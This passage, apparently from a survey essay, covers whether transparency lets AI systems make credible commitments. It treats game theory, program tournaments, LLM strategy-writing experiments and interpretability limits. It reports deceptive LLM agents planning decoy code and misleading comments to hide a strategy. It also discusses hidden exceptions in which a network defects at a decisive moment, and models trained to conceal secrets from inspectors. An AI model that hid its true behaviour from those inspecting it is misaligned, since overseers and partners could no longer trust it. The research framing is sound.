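More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. At caution 1, they cooperate only under full transparency, because any weaker signal leaves some probability on every program in the library, including the one that always defects. Cooperation requires less transparency with syntactic signals than with behavioural ones at caution levels of 0.7 and below, but more at 0.8 and 0.9.

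Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low behavioural transparency where they cycle endlessly and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. Above it, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but no simulated population ended there.

The exact thresholds depend on this library and this game. The programs also know the complete list of possible opponents and start by treating each as equally likely, an advantage that a reader of neural networks lacks. Two pairings in the library, both involving DUPOC, depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. The main results assume by convention that DUPOC does not find the proof it needs, and Duclaux and colleagues claim a single threshold only under that assumption. If DUPOC does find the proof, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperation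 also appears in patches at low transparency, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency always supports more cooperation, since a more informative signal helps a program detect cheating but may also change how the program itself behaves.

### Error rates and the size of the temptation

A simpler calculation shows how accurate an inspection has to be. It uses the standard payoffs and is an illustration, not a published result. B inspects A, then cooperates if A passes and defects if A fails. A true cooperator passes with probability q, and a disguised defector passes with probability e.

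An honest A gets 2 if it passes and −1 if it fails, so it expects 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1. A disguised defector gets 3 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so it expects 3e. Honesty pays if

3q − 1 ≥ 3e.

If q is 0.9, honesty is worth 1.7, and e may be as high as 0.57. B's inspection can miss more than half of all disguised defectors and still make honesty the better choice, because successful cheating gains A only 1 point more than successful cooperation. If the temptation payoff, which is what A gets by defecting against a cooperator, rises from 3 to 12, the condition becomes 1.7 ≥ 12e, so e must stay below about 0.14. With a temptation payoff of 100, e must stay below 0.017, so an inspection that is accurate enough for routine trade may be useless when one betrayal would win nearly everything.

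Wrongly rejecting honest systems also weakens the incentive to be honest. If q falls to 0.6, the payoff from honesty is only 0.8, and the highest tolerable e falls to 0.27 for a temptation payoff of 3 and to 0.07 for a payoff of 12.

If a deviation is undetectable, a disguised defector passes as often as an honest system (e = q), and the condition fails however large q is. With the standard payoffs, the two rates have to differ by at least one third. The relevant e is likely to be higher than an average over sample cases suggests, because a system that intends to cheat will look for the disguise that passes most often.

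### Noise and the value of commitment

In that calculation, B follows a fixed rule. If B is free to decide after seeing the result, even a tiny error rate can remove the advantage of commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied games in which one player moves first and another responds after observing the move. The first player can benefit by committing to an action that the second has to adapt to, but Bagwell found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates this advantage.

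An invented game shows why. Player A either keeps its word or cheats, and its payoffs are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, player B does best by trusting A if A keeps its word.

| | B trusts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its word** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **A cheats** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B sees A's choice perfectly before responding, A keeps its word, B trusts it, and both get 2. If B's reading of A is wrong 1% of the time, the only pure equilibrium is for A to cheat and B to refuse, just as if B could see nothing. In an equilibrium where A always kept its word, B would know this and treat any reading that showed cheating as an error. B would therefore trust A whatever the reading showed, and A would gain by cheating, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

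Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on considering only pure equilibria. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, with an outcome close to the perfect-observation outcome when the noise is small. They also showed that players would choose this equilibrium under one theory of equilibrium selection.

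The invented game has such an equilibrium too. With 1% errors, A keeps its word about 98% of the time, and B trusts A after every good reading and about 66% of bad ones. At these rates, a bad reading is twice as likely to come from cheating as from an error, so trusting A after one gives B an expected 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0, the same as refusing. For A, cheating raises the chance of refusal by one third, which lowers its expected payoff by 3 × 1/3 = 1 point, the same amount it gains by cheating. A averages 1.99 and B 1.94, against 2 each with perfect observation, so the commitment keeps nearly all its value. This depends on A cheating just often enough for B to take bad readings seriously.

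Later work supports the reply for most games. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with any number of players, small noise leaves at least one perfect-observation outcome approximately intact unless payoffs coincide in special ways. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, describes an exception in which the first mover must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price. In that case, no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome under perfect observation. In the laboratory test reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's with signals of different quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts.

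AI systems might avoid the problem if both commit. If B's program refuses after every bad reading, whatever B believes about A, then A expects 1.97 from keeping its word and 0.03 from cheating. But B would rather trust a partner it is sure of, so A needs to verify that B's program will refuse. If A's reading of B is also noisy, B's commitment faces the same difficulty as A's.

### When looking costs something

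Even a perfect reading may do little good if it is costly for B. If A is certain to keep its word, B has no reason to look, and if B never looks, A does better by cheating. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, including models of firms that choose their output in turn, a small cost of observing the first mover leads to the same payoffs as no observation. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), however, shows that contests in which the second mover can choose how precisely to observe the first, at a cost, have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

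One software player can inspect another by running a copy of it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) define a game in which one player can give up c units of payoff to learn the other's action and then make its best reply. They assume that the simulating player never carries out a threat or a promise against its own interest. Simulation is then worthless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply to either action is to defect. The simulating programs in the previous section sustain cooperation because they copy the simulated action even when defecting would give them a higher payoff.

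In the trust game above, by contrast, simulation can help. Suppose simulating A lowers B's payoff by 0.1. The game then has an equilibrium, again worked out here only as an illustration, in which A keeps its word 90% of the time and B simulates A a third of the time, otherwise trusting it blindly. A expects 2 from keeping its word and 3 × 2/3 = 2 from cheating. B expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 from blind trust and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 from simulation. Both are therefore willing to randomise.

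In this equilibrium, for any simulation cost c up to two thirds, A cheats with probability c, so a lower cost makes A more honest. How often B simulates depends on A's temptation to cheat, not on the cost. If A's payoff from cheating were 12 instead of 3, B would have to simulate five times in six. B bears the whole cost, with an average payoff of 2 − 3c, while A gets 2. However low the cost, there is also an equilibrium in which A cheats and B refuses without simulating.

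Kovařík and colleagues define simulation so that the simulating player learns the action its partner actually takes, including the result of any randomising. A real system would therefore need its partner's random numbers as well as its program, and the copy it runs would have to behave as the original will.

### Cooperation with similar agents

Full transparency works poorly for neural networks, because a network that read another of the same size would have to take in at least as many numbers as it has parameters. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study agents that see only a single number, a noisy measure of how differently they make the decision at hand. A mediator could supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

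In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is no larger than that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. The payoffs are the standard ones with one point added to each, which leaves the incentives unchanged. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate.

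Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so A cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. B cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. A saves 1 point in the 20% of cases where it defects, an average gain of 0.2, but loses 3 points in the 10% of cases where B now defects, an average loss of 0.3. A is worse off, so a threshold of 1 for both is an equilibrium.

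This cooperation is not guaranteed. Any equal pair of thresholds between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, so the players could settle on 0.5 and each cooperate half the time. With thresholds of 0 or below, they always defect. Cooperation also depends on the shape of the noise. If the other player's cooperation is worth 2 points instead of 3 and the noise follows a bell curve, then in equilibrium neither threshold is above the centre of the curve, so each player cooperates at most half the time.

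Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For every outcome that gives each player at least its minimax value, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The proof tailors the measure to the outcome, setting it to 0 if both players submit the prescribed policies and to 1 if either departs from them. The theorem therefore shows that a single number can in principle support any of these outcomes, but not that a natural measure of similarity would.

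Natural measures may also help the players agree on terms, which reading each other's code does not do. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, as it is here. They require a measure that treats both players alike, never rates a different policy as closer than an exact copy, and gives little information when the measured difference is large. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without being worse for the other. If their payoffs differed, the player with less could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

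They then tested whether neural networks could learn similarity-based cooperation in a more complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation scores −1 for each player and full defection −5. They trained two networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other's current version. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparatory training, but soon became less cooperative when trained against each other.

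The score must also be hard to manipulate. In the threshold example, an agent is fully described by its threshold, so any change in its behaviour affects the score. A measure based on two networks' weights, training history or answers to sample questions might rate them as nearly identical even if one would defect at the decisive moment. That network could then deviate undetected, and the cooperative equilibrium would disappear.

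### Private information and conditional disclosure

Agreements can also fail because one side knows facts that the other doesn't, even if both would keep their word. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example about war. Country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight and both suffer losses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, then in the only equilibrium, country 2 goes to war if its army is strong.

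A strong country 2 could try to avert the war by inviting inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would then launch a sneak attack, which it won't risk without that knowledge because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead. This differs from the cases economists have found in which players who can prove what they know often end up revealing everything, since silence looks like an admission of weakness.

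DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this problem by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices before determining what to reveal and how to act. For example, Country 2's device could disclose everything if the other country's device will offer a settlement that reflects the true balance of strength and will not exploit the weak point, and otherwise disclose nothing. In general, each device shares its player's information with devices that match the agreed plan. If one player departs from the plan, the others share information only among themselves and choose the actions that hurt that player most.

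They prove that such devices can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect under this punishment, given its private information. These include efficient outcomes, which no alternative could improve for one player without harming another. Without conditional disclosure, the devices in earlier work by the economist Françoise Forges could support only agreements under which no player would gain by lying about its information. That restriction does not apply here because the disclosures are verifiable, so players cannot lie.

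These devices recognise each other by identity and so are as brittle as programs that cooperate only with exact copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend Oesterheld's simulating program. Their version discloses its information and follows the agreed plan if the others do the same in simulation, and with a small probability ε it does so without checking. The programs share random numbers so that they skip the check together. They have no access to their depth in the chain of simulations, because a program with that information could cooperate in simulation and defect in the real interaction.

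Skipping the check makes the programs slightly exploitable. A cheater can expect to gain at most the largest payoff in the game multiplied by [(1 − ε)⁻² − 1], which is about 2% of that payoff for ε = 0.01 and 11% for ε = 0.05.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the abilities their theorem requires. A player would have to show that the code it shares is the code that governs its behaviour. Sharing code could also reveal the player's private information before any device has agreed to disclose it. A modular design might solve this by letting a system reveal its strategy without revealing what it knows. Another possible solution is a secure box, which both sides would have to trust, where copies of the agents read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only what the devices decide, and the box deletes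 its contents if any copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has refused to disclose.

A neural network's commitments may also be implicit in its weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated in advance. DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulating programs would need less of this coordination than devices that check for an exact match.

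## Tournaments and experiments with players that read each other

The theorems establish what transparent programs can achieve, but not which programs people or AI models would write, or how well those programs would read each other. A few tournaments and experiments since 2013 have examined these questions. Their players read short programs or texts, or learn very simple games, and the organiser guarantees that what one player reads is what the other runs. These studies therefore can't show whether an AI system could read a large trained network, or whether a system would follow the procedure it disclosed.

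### Programs written by people

In 2013, a member of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for computer programs, which had 21 entries. Each program played a single round against every other program. It received its opponent's source code, which it could analyse or run, and had ten seconds to choose a move.

The tournament's three highest scorers, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) cites this as a sign of how thoroughly the attempts at analysis failed. But luck had a large effect on the official scores. Three programs that behaved identically, always cooperating, scored 24, 26 and 28. When someone later reran the tournament 100 times, the winner's average of 34.95 put it third, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh.

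The two programs that ranked highest on these averages used their opponents' code but almost never cooperated. The top program cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that tried to simulate it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. The runner-up copied the move it predicted its opponent would make, but only if the opponent seemed to be simulating it properly. Its author expected many similar entries and plenty of mutual cooperation, but in the official run it defected against everyone.

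The 2013 tournament is stronger evidence that defection did well against those entrants than that random play did. A program benefits from cooperating conditionally only if it meets others that can recognise a conditional cooperator, and few entrants wrote such programs. Random programs also cause trouble for a program that simulates its opponent, because the simulated move and the real one are drawn independently.

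A second tournament, in 2014, hid the source code and gave programs a built-in way to run each other instead. Eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds, with the lowest scorers eliminated in stages, and the organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times. In 963 of these runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated throughout. All three simulated their opponent to find out whether it would punish defection, and cooperated only if it would. Another program won 32 runs outright by defecting just before the end of a match.

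The programs cooperated far more than in 2013, but repeated play can explain most of the difference. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, can sustain cooperation between programs that have no access to each other's code. One entry played a strict version of it without simulating other programs and had the second-highest average score in the opening stage. The programmer who wrote one of the joint winners thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well as his program.

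Simulation had a more distinctive use against defection at the end of a match. Both programs can identify the last round, so either can defect there without facing retaliation. A program that can simulate that round can detect the coming defection and punish it in earlier rounds. In one pairing, however, this precaution backfired. One program began each match by simulating its opponent's last move, and defected in every round unless the simulated move was cooperation. Because it did not simulate in the last round, one of the joint winners classified it as a program that would not retaliate and was set to defect in that round. The first program detected this and defected from the start. Both programs got 100 points instead of 300, although each would cooperate with partners it classified correctly.

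### Players that learn

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied players that adjust their policies through reinforcement learning. Each learner could predict how its opponent would respond to it. To prevent an endless chain of predictions, each also had to sometimes ignore its opponent, much as Oesterheld's simulating program does.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites this work as showing that transparent learners do not converge on cooperation. Hutter, however, reports that learners that also anticipated how their behaviour would change their opponent's learning reliably reached mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The failures came in Chicken, where each learner tried to make the other give way and both sometimes ended up with the worst outcome. Transparency helped these learners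 keep to a mutually beneficial agreement, but it did not help them choose between possible agreements.

### Language models as readers of code

A large language model can interpret unfamiliar code without running it or proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a benchmark called SPARC to measure how well models do this. It contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing Python library. The programs average 76 lines, and the longest has 278. The model reads a program and predicts whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the correct answer.

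Names and comments can reveal a strategy, so the researchers tested three versions of the code. The "masked" version had uninformative class names and no comments. The "obfuscated" version also replaced nearly all other names with random strings. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers told the other models to reason step by step.

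| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%. The best models did much better even when the names in the program were meaningless, so they must have followed some of its logic. Reasoning before answering was important, since Mistral Small scored only 40.2% on the original code when it had to answer immediately.

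All the models did worse on average with the 85 programs that make random choices, and part of this may be unavoidable. A program that has a 5% chance of defecting each round will cooperate for ten rounds in about 60% of runs. If the correct answer comes from one run, even a reader that understands such a program perfectly will often be wrong.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent that can tell whether an opponent's code is conditionally cooperative can decide to reciprocate. But their SPARC question is narrower and doesn't cover what a program would do after a defection, which a reader has to know to judge a commitment. The answer is "yes" both for tit-for-tat, which punishes defection, and for a program that always cooperates, which can be exploited forever.

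Whether an error rate of about 12% is low enough also depends on the stakes, as the calculation in the previous section showed. Nobody wrote the programs in this library to mislead a reader. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

### Language models as writers of strategies

In the same study, agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also wrote programs to play against each other. In each match, an agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program, which played ten rounds. While playing, the program received the opponent's current code and could analyse it. The agent saw only the code its opponent had used in earlier matches. Each pair of agents played ten matches, rewriting their programs between matches, and the researchers repeated the series ten times.

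The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns a point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each agent one of three aims. Selfish agents were told to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents also tried to score well, but without deceiving or harming their opponent, and they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents were allowed to mislead their opponent, including through the way their code looked.

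Agents of every type did best against cooperative partners. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited these partners moderately, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints (programs meant mainly to mislead) with any frequency. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences.

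One deceptive agent's program from the Coin Game shows why the weak results of deception are poor evidence of how well transparency protects against it. The agent had read its opponent's earlier code and worked out that the opponent followed a simple, predictable rule. It planned to look one move ahead, simulate the opponent's reply and pick the best move. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule but never ran, and a comment describing the real method as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program contains neither. Anyone reading it can see the look-ahead, and the only trace of concealment is some bland function names. The misleading comment was never possible, because the instructions for the programming step forbade comments.

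Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also found that the programs' choices depended most on the opponent's code in the first match, and far less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and converged on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves. The agents still adapted to each other between matches, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later strategies to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one, but within a match their programs relied on the history of play. The researchers did not run the same games with the code hidden, so the experiment can't separate the effect of transparency from that of repetition.

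### Which types survive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs between types to calculate which types would spread in a population where high scorers become more common, much as Duclaux and colleagues did for their library of programs.

In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, and which one emerged depended on the starting mixture. The researchers suggest that cooperation does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write, while a good cooperative strategy for the Coin Game has to deal with positions and movement. Tit-for-tat is also well known, and the model's training data probably included many descriptions of it.

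The paper describes the stable populations as approximate program equilibria. This is weaker than what the theorems establish, because the only alternatives considered were agents with one of the other two instructions. The calculation also used average payoffs and does not rule out an unwritten program that would beat them all.

In a further test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with opponents whose code resembled their own. Two such programs, written separately, played 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. The test does not establish that comparing code for similarity avoids the brittleness of programs that cooperate only with exact copies, because the instructions also recommended starting with cooperation and falling back on a strategy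 such as tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did only that would cooperate in every round, however dissimilar their code.

### Newer models and one-shot games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms in a benchmark of language-model agents playing games where individual and joint interests conflict: repetition, reputation, third-party mediators and binding contracts. According to Glass, models with stronger reasoning defected more readily in the benchmark when they played only once. Defection is the dominant strategy in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and the result suggests that greater capability alone will not make agents cooperate.

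None of the four mechanisms has the players read each other's strategies. Glass proposes adding this as a fifth and argues that the reasoning that leads a model to defect against an opaque opponent would lead it to cooperate conditionally with one it can read. Nobody has tested this directly. The models in Glass's experiment applied strategies that someone else had written, so their decisions don't show what strategies they would choose.

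### Strategies in plain language

Glass's experiment, the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, uses short texts instead of code as strategies. A language model reads both players' texts and determines what the first player's text implies. Glass argues that a program using an AI to analyse its opponent's code acts on the AI's description of the opponent, so the description might as well be the strategy.

One player, the "dictator", controls 60 units and either shares them equally with the recipient or takes them all. The recipient has no move. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and sets the value of v units at the natural logarithm ln(1 + v). Taking everything is worth ln 61, or 4.11, to the dictator, while sharing is worth ln 31, or 3.43, to each player. By sharing, the dictator gives up 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much.

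Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against a copy of itself. A strategy's total payoff over the two roles is 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if both take, 7.55 if it takes while the other shares, and 3.43 if it shares while the other takes. These payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each pair of strategies is in effect playing that game.

Glass reported results for nine strategies. For each strategy, the table shows how many of the nine it shares with and how many share with it when the judge is Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic.

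| Strategy | When it shares | Shares with | Receives from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient shares only with cooperative strategies | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient reciprocates, and does not share with those who don't | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
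| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's choice depends in a complex way on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Conditional strategies did best because a strategy gains about five times as many points from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Mirror gives up 8 × 0.68 = 5.4 points by sharing with eight strategies, while Selfish gives up nothing, but Mirror receives seven more shares than Selfish, worth 24 points. Generous does badly because it would share with anyone, so Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator and Intelligence all take from it.

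Six of the nine strategies, all but the top three, are "weakly dominated", meaning that some other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Such rankings depend on who is playing. Glass points out that no strategy could be best against every conceivable opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that recognises that strategy and treats it badly. A population of only Selfish players is still an equilibrium, as mutual defection is in the program games.

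The result also depends on the assumption that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If 60 units were worth twice as much as 30, sharing would move value from one player to the other without creating any. Glass finds that the population then settles on a four-way tie between Selfish and the top three strategies. If sharing were worth less than half as much as taking, Selfish would dominate. An AI system that wants unlimited resources and values each unit as much as the last would therefore have no reason from this experiment to share.

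### Cooperative strategies that punish each other

Two strategies meant to discourage selfish play punish each other even though each can read the other perfectly. Cooperation coalition takes from strategies that share too freely, because their generosity helps selfish strategies survive. Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from an unconditional sharer. Chivalry shares too freely by Cooperation coalition's standard, and Cooperation coalition would take from an unconditional sharer, so each takes from the other. Their two games produce a total value of 8.2, compared with 13.7 if both had shared.

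The conflict affects which strategies survive. In Glass's population model, authors tend to choose strategies that score well against the current mixture. When this tendency is strong, the population can settle in one of two states. About 80% of 2,000 random starting points led to an equal split between Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous disappeared. The rest led to a mixture of Chivalry, Mirror and three other strategies, including Generous, which survives because Chivalry punishes those who exploit it. Nearly every encounter is cooperative in both states, and total welfare differs by only 0.3%, so the two sides suffer heavy losses in a conflict whose result makes little difference overall.

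Unconditional generosity does poorly even as a way of helping others. Glass calculated what would happen if a group of authors who cared only about total welfare all submitted the same strategy and the other authors adapted. The Generous strategy ranked eighth of nine, ahead only of Selfish, because self-interested authors respond with strategies that exploit it.

Three of the conditional strategies, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence, judge a recipient by its general character, not by how it would treat them. As a result, all three share with Cooperation coalition, which takes from them. A player whose text passes a general test of cooperativeness can still take everything from the player reading it. The scores partly hide this flaw.

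### Disagreements between judges

A model that interprets ordinary language can recognise the same strategy in different words, which a program that compares texts cannot do, but it can also misread. To see how much the results depended on the judge, Glass had two more models decide all 81 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, agreed with the original judge on 79 and Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, on 78. Safety filters wrongly blocked Fable 5 from answering eight cases, all involving Chivalry's text, so an older Claude model decided those.

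All three judges agreed on the simple cases. They split two to one in five others, each time in favor of the original decision. They disagreed about whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocity, whether Cooperation coalition should punish Anti-exploiter and Universalizability, and how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should classify each other. These questions concern how a strategy treats third parties, and the texts are somewhat ambiguous about them.

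When the judge misreads a strategy, that strategy loses far more than the one whose rule the judge is applying. A recipient wrongly classed as uncooperative loses 3.43, while a dictator that wrongly shares loses 0.68. A strategy therefore benefits from being easy to understand as well as cooperative. Mirror leads Cooperation coalition by only 0.05 points, so a single changed decision could reverse their order, but no single change would lift Generous above any conditional strategy.

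High agreement between the judges also doesn't mean that the texts settle every case. If Mirror meets a copy of itself, each shares if and only if the other would, so the rule is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem resolves a similar circularity for two copies of DUPOC, but nothing in Mirror's text resolves this one. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to work through the question, it compared Mirror to tit-for-tat and concluded that such strategies cooperate. Glass thinks the writer of such a text would probably want this, but attributes the choice to the judge, not to the strategy. If each player relied on its own judge and the judges resolved the circularity differently, one player would share and the other would take, even though both had published the same promise.

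## Measurements of how far trained networks can be read

The programs in the tournaments were short enough for a reader to work through. A reader that has a trained network's weights can run the network on any input and see the output, but it can't derive from the weights what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. There are also too many possible inputs to try them all. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

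Testing a network on a sample of inputs gives statistical assurance at best. If 10,000 randomly drawn test cases produce no betrayal, a reader can be 95% confident that the network betrays its partner in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases drawn the same way. This offers little protection against a system that stands to gain from cheating, because such a system can wait for a case unlike those in the sample.

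Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, could support a commitment in three ways. A reader might explain a decision the network has already made, as an investigator would after a broken agreement. It might predict what the network will decide in new situations, which a partner wants to know before agreeing. Or it might rule out a hidden exception, a rare condition under which the network would abandon its usual behaviour. Ruling out exceptions is by far the hardest, but the theorem about undetectable deviations implies that explaining the network's other decisions well is not enough to support a commitment.

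### Tracing a single decision

Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer and then uses to predict the next token. Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of artificial neurons process the information at each one. Labelling neurons one by one doesn't work well, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

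In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic got around this by training a more readable substitute for the neuron layers. The substitute's units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given input, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. The researchers used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024.

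The largest substitute left the test model's most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. These were only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, and they can calculate how much each feature contributed to the others and to the answer.

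The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the traced steps, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did use the intermediate step, although it also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

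This is good evidence about one decision, but the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing. They chose to publish cases where it had succeeded.

These failures matter for commitment. One prompt was a request for malicious software with its letters scrambled. At the scrambled words, the tracing found almost nothing but correction terms, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues think this is unsurprising because the prompt is unlike the text they trained the substitute on. A hidden exception would probably also involve unusual input. The traces also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity decided the outcome. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and recognising a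 familiar name suppresses them. The researchers found this only by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. Likewise, a trace of a system's decision to keep an agreement would not show the inactive features that would have made it break the agreement.

To predict what a model will do, a reader would want to understand how its features connect in general, not only on one chosen prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found most of the connections hard to interpret because unrelated features interfere with one another, though they could work out how the model adds small numbers. They predicted the effects of altering a feature reasonably accurately one layer later, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. Circuit tracing can therefore explain some past decisions and predict the effects of some small changes to an already analysed prompt.

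### Models that describe activations

Another approach is to train a language model to take in a second model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained these "oracles" on about a million examples and tested them on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal, and the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than starting the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and letting the model continue, a method that doesn't use the model's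 internals.

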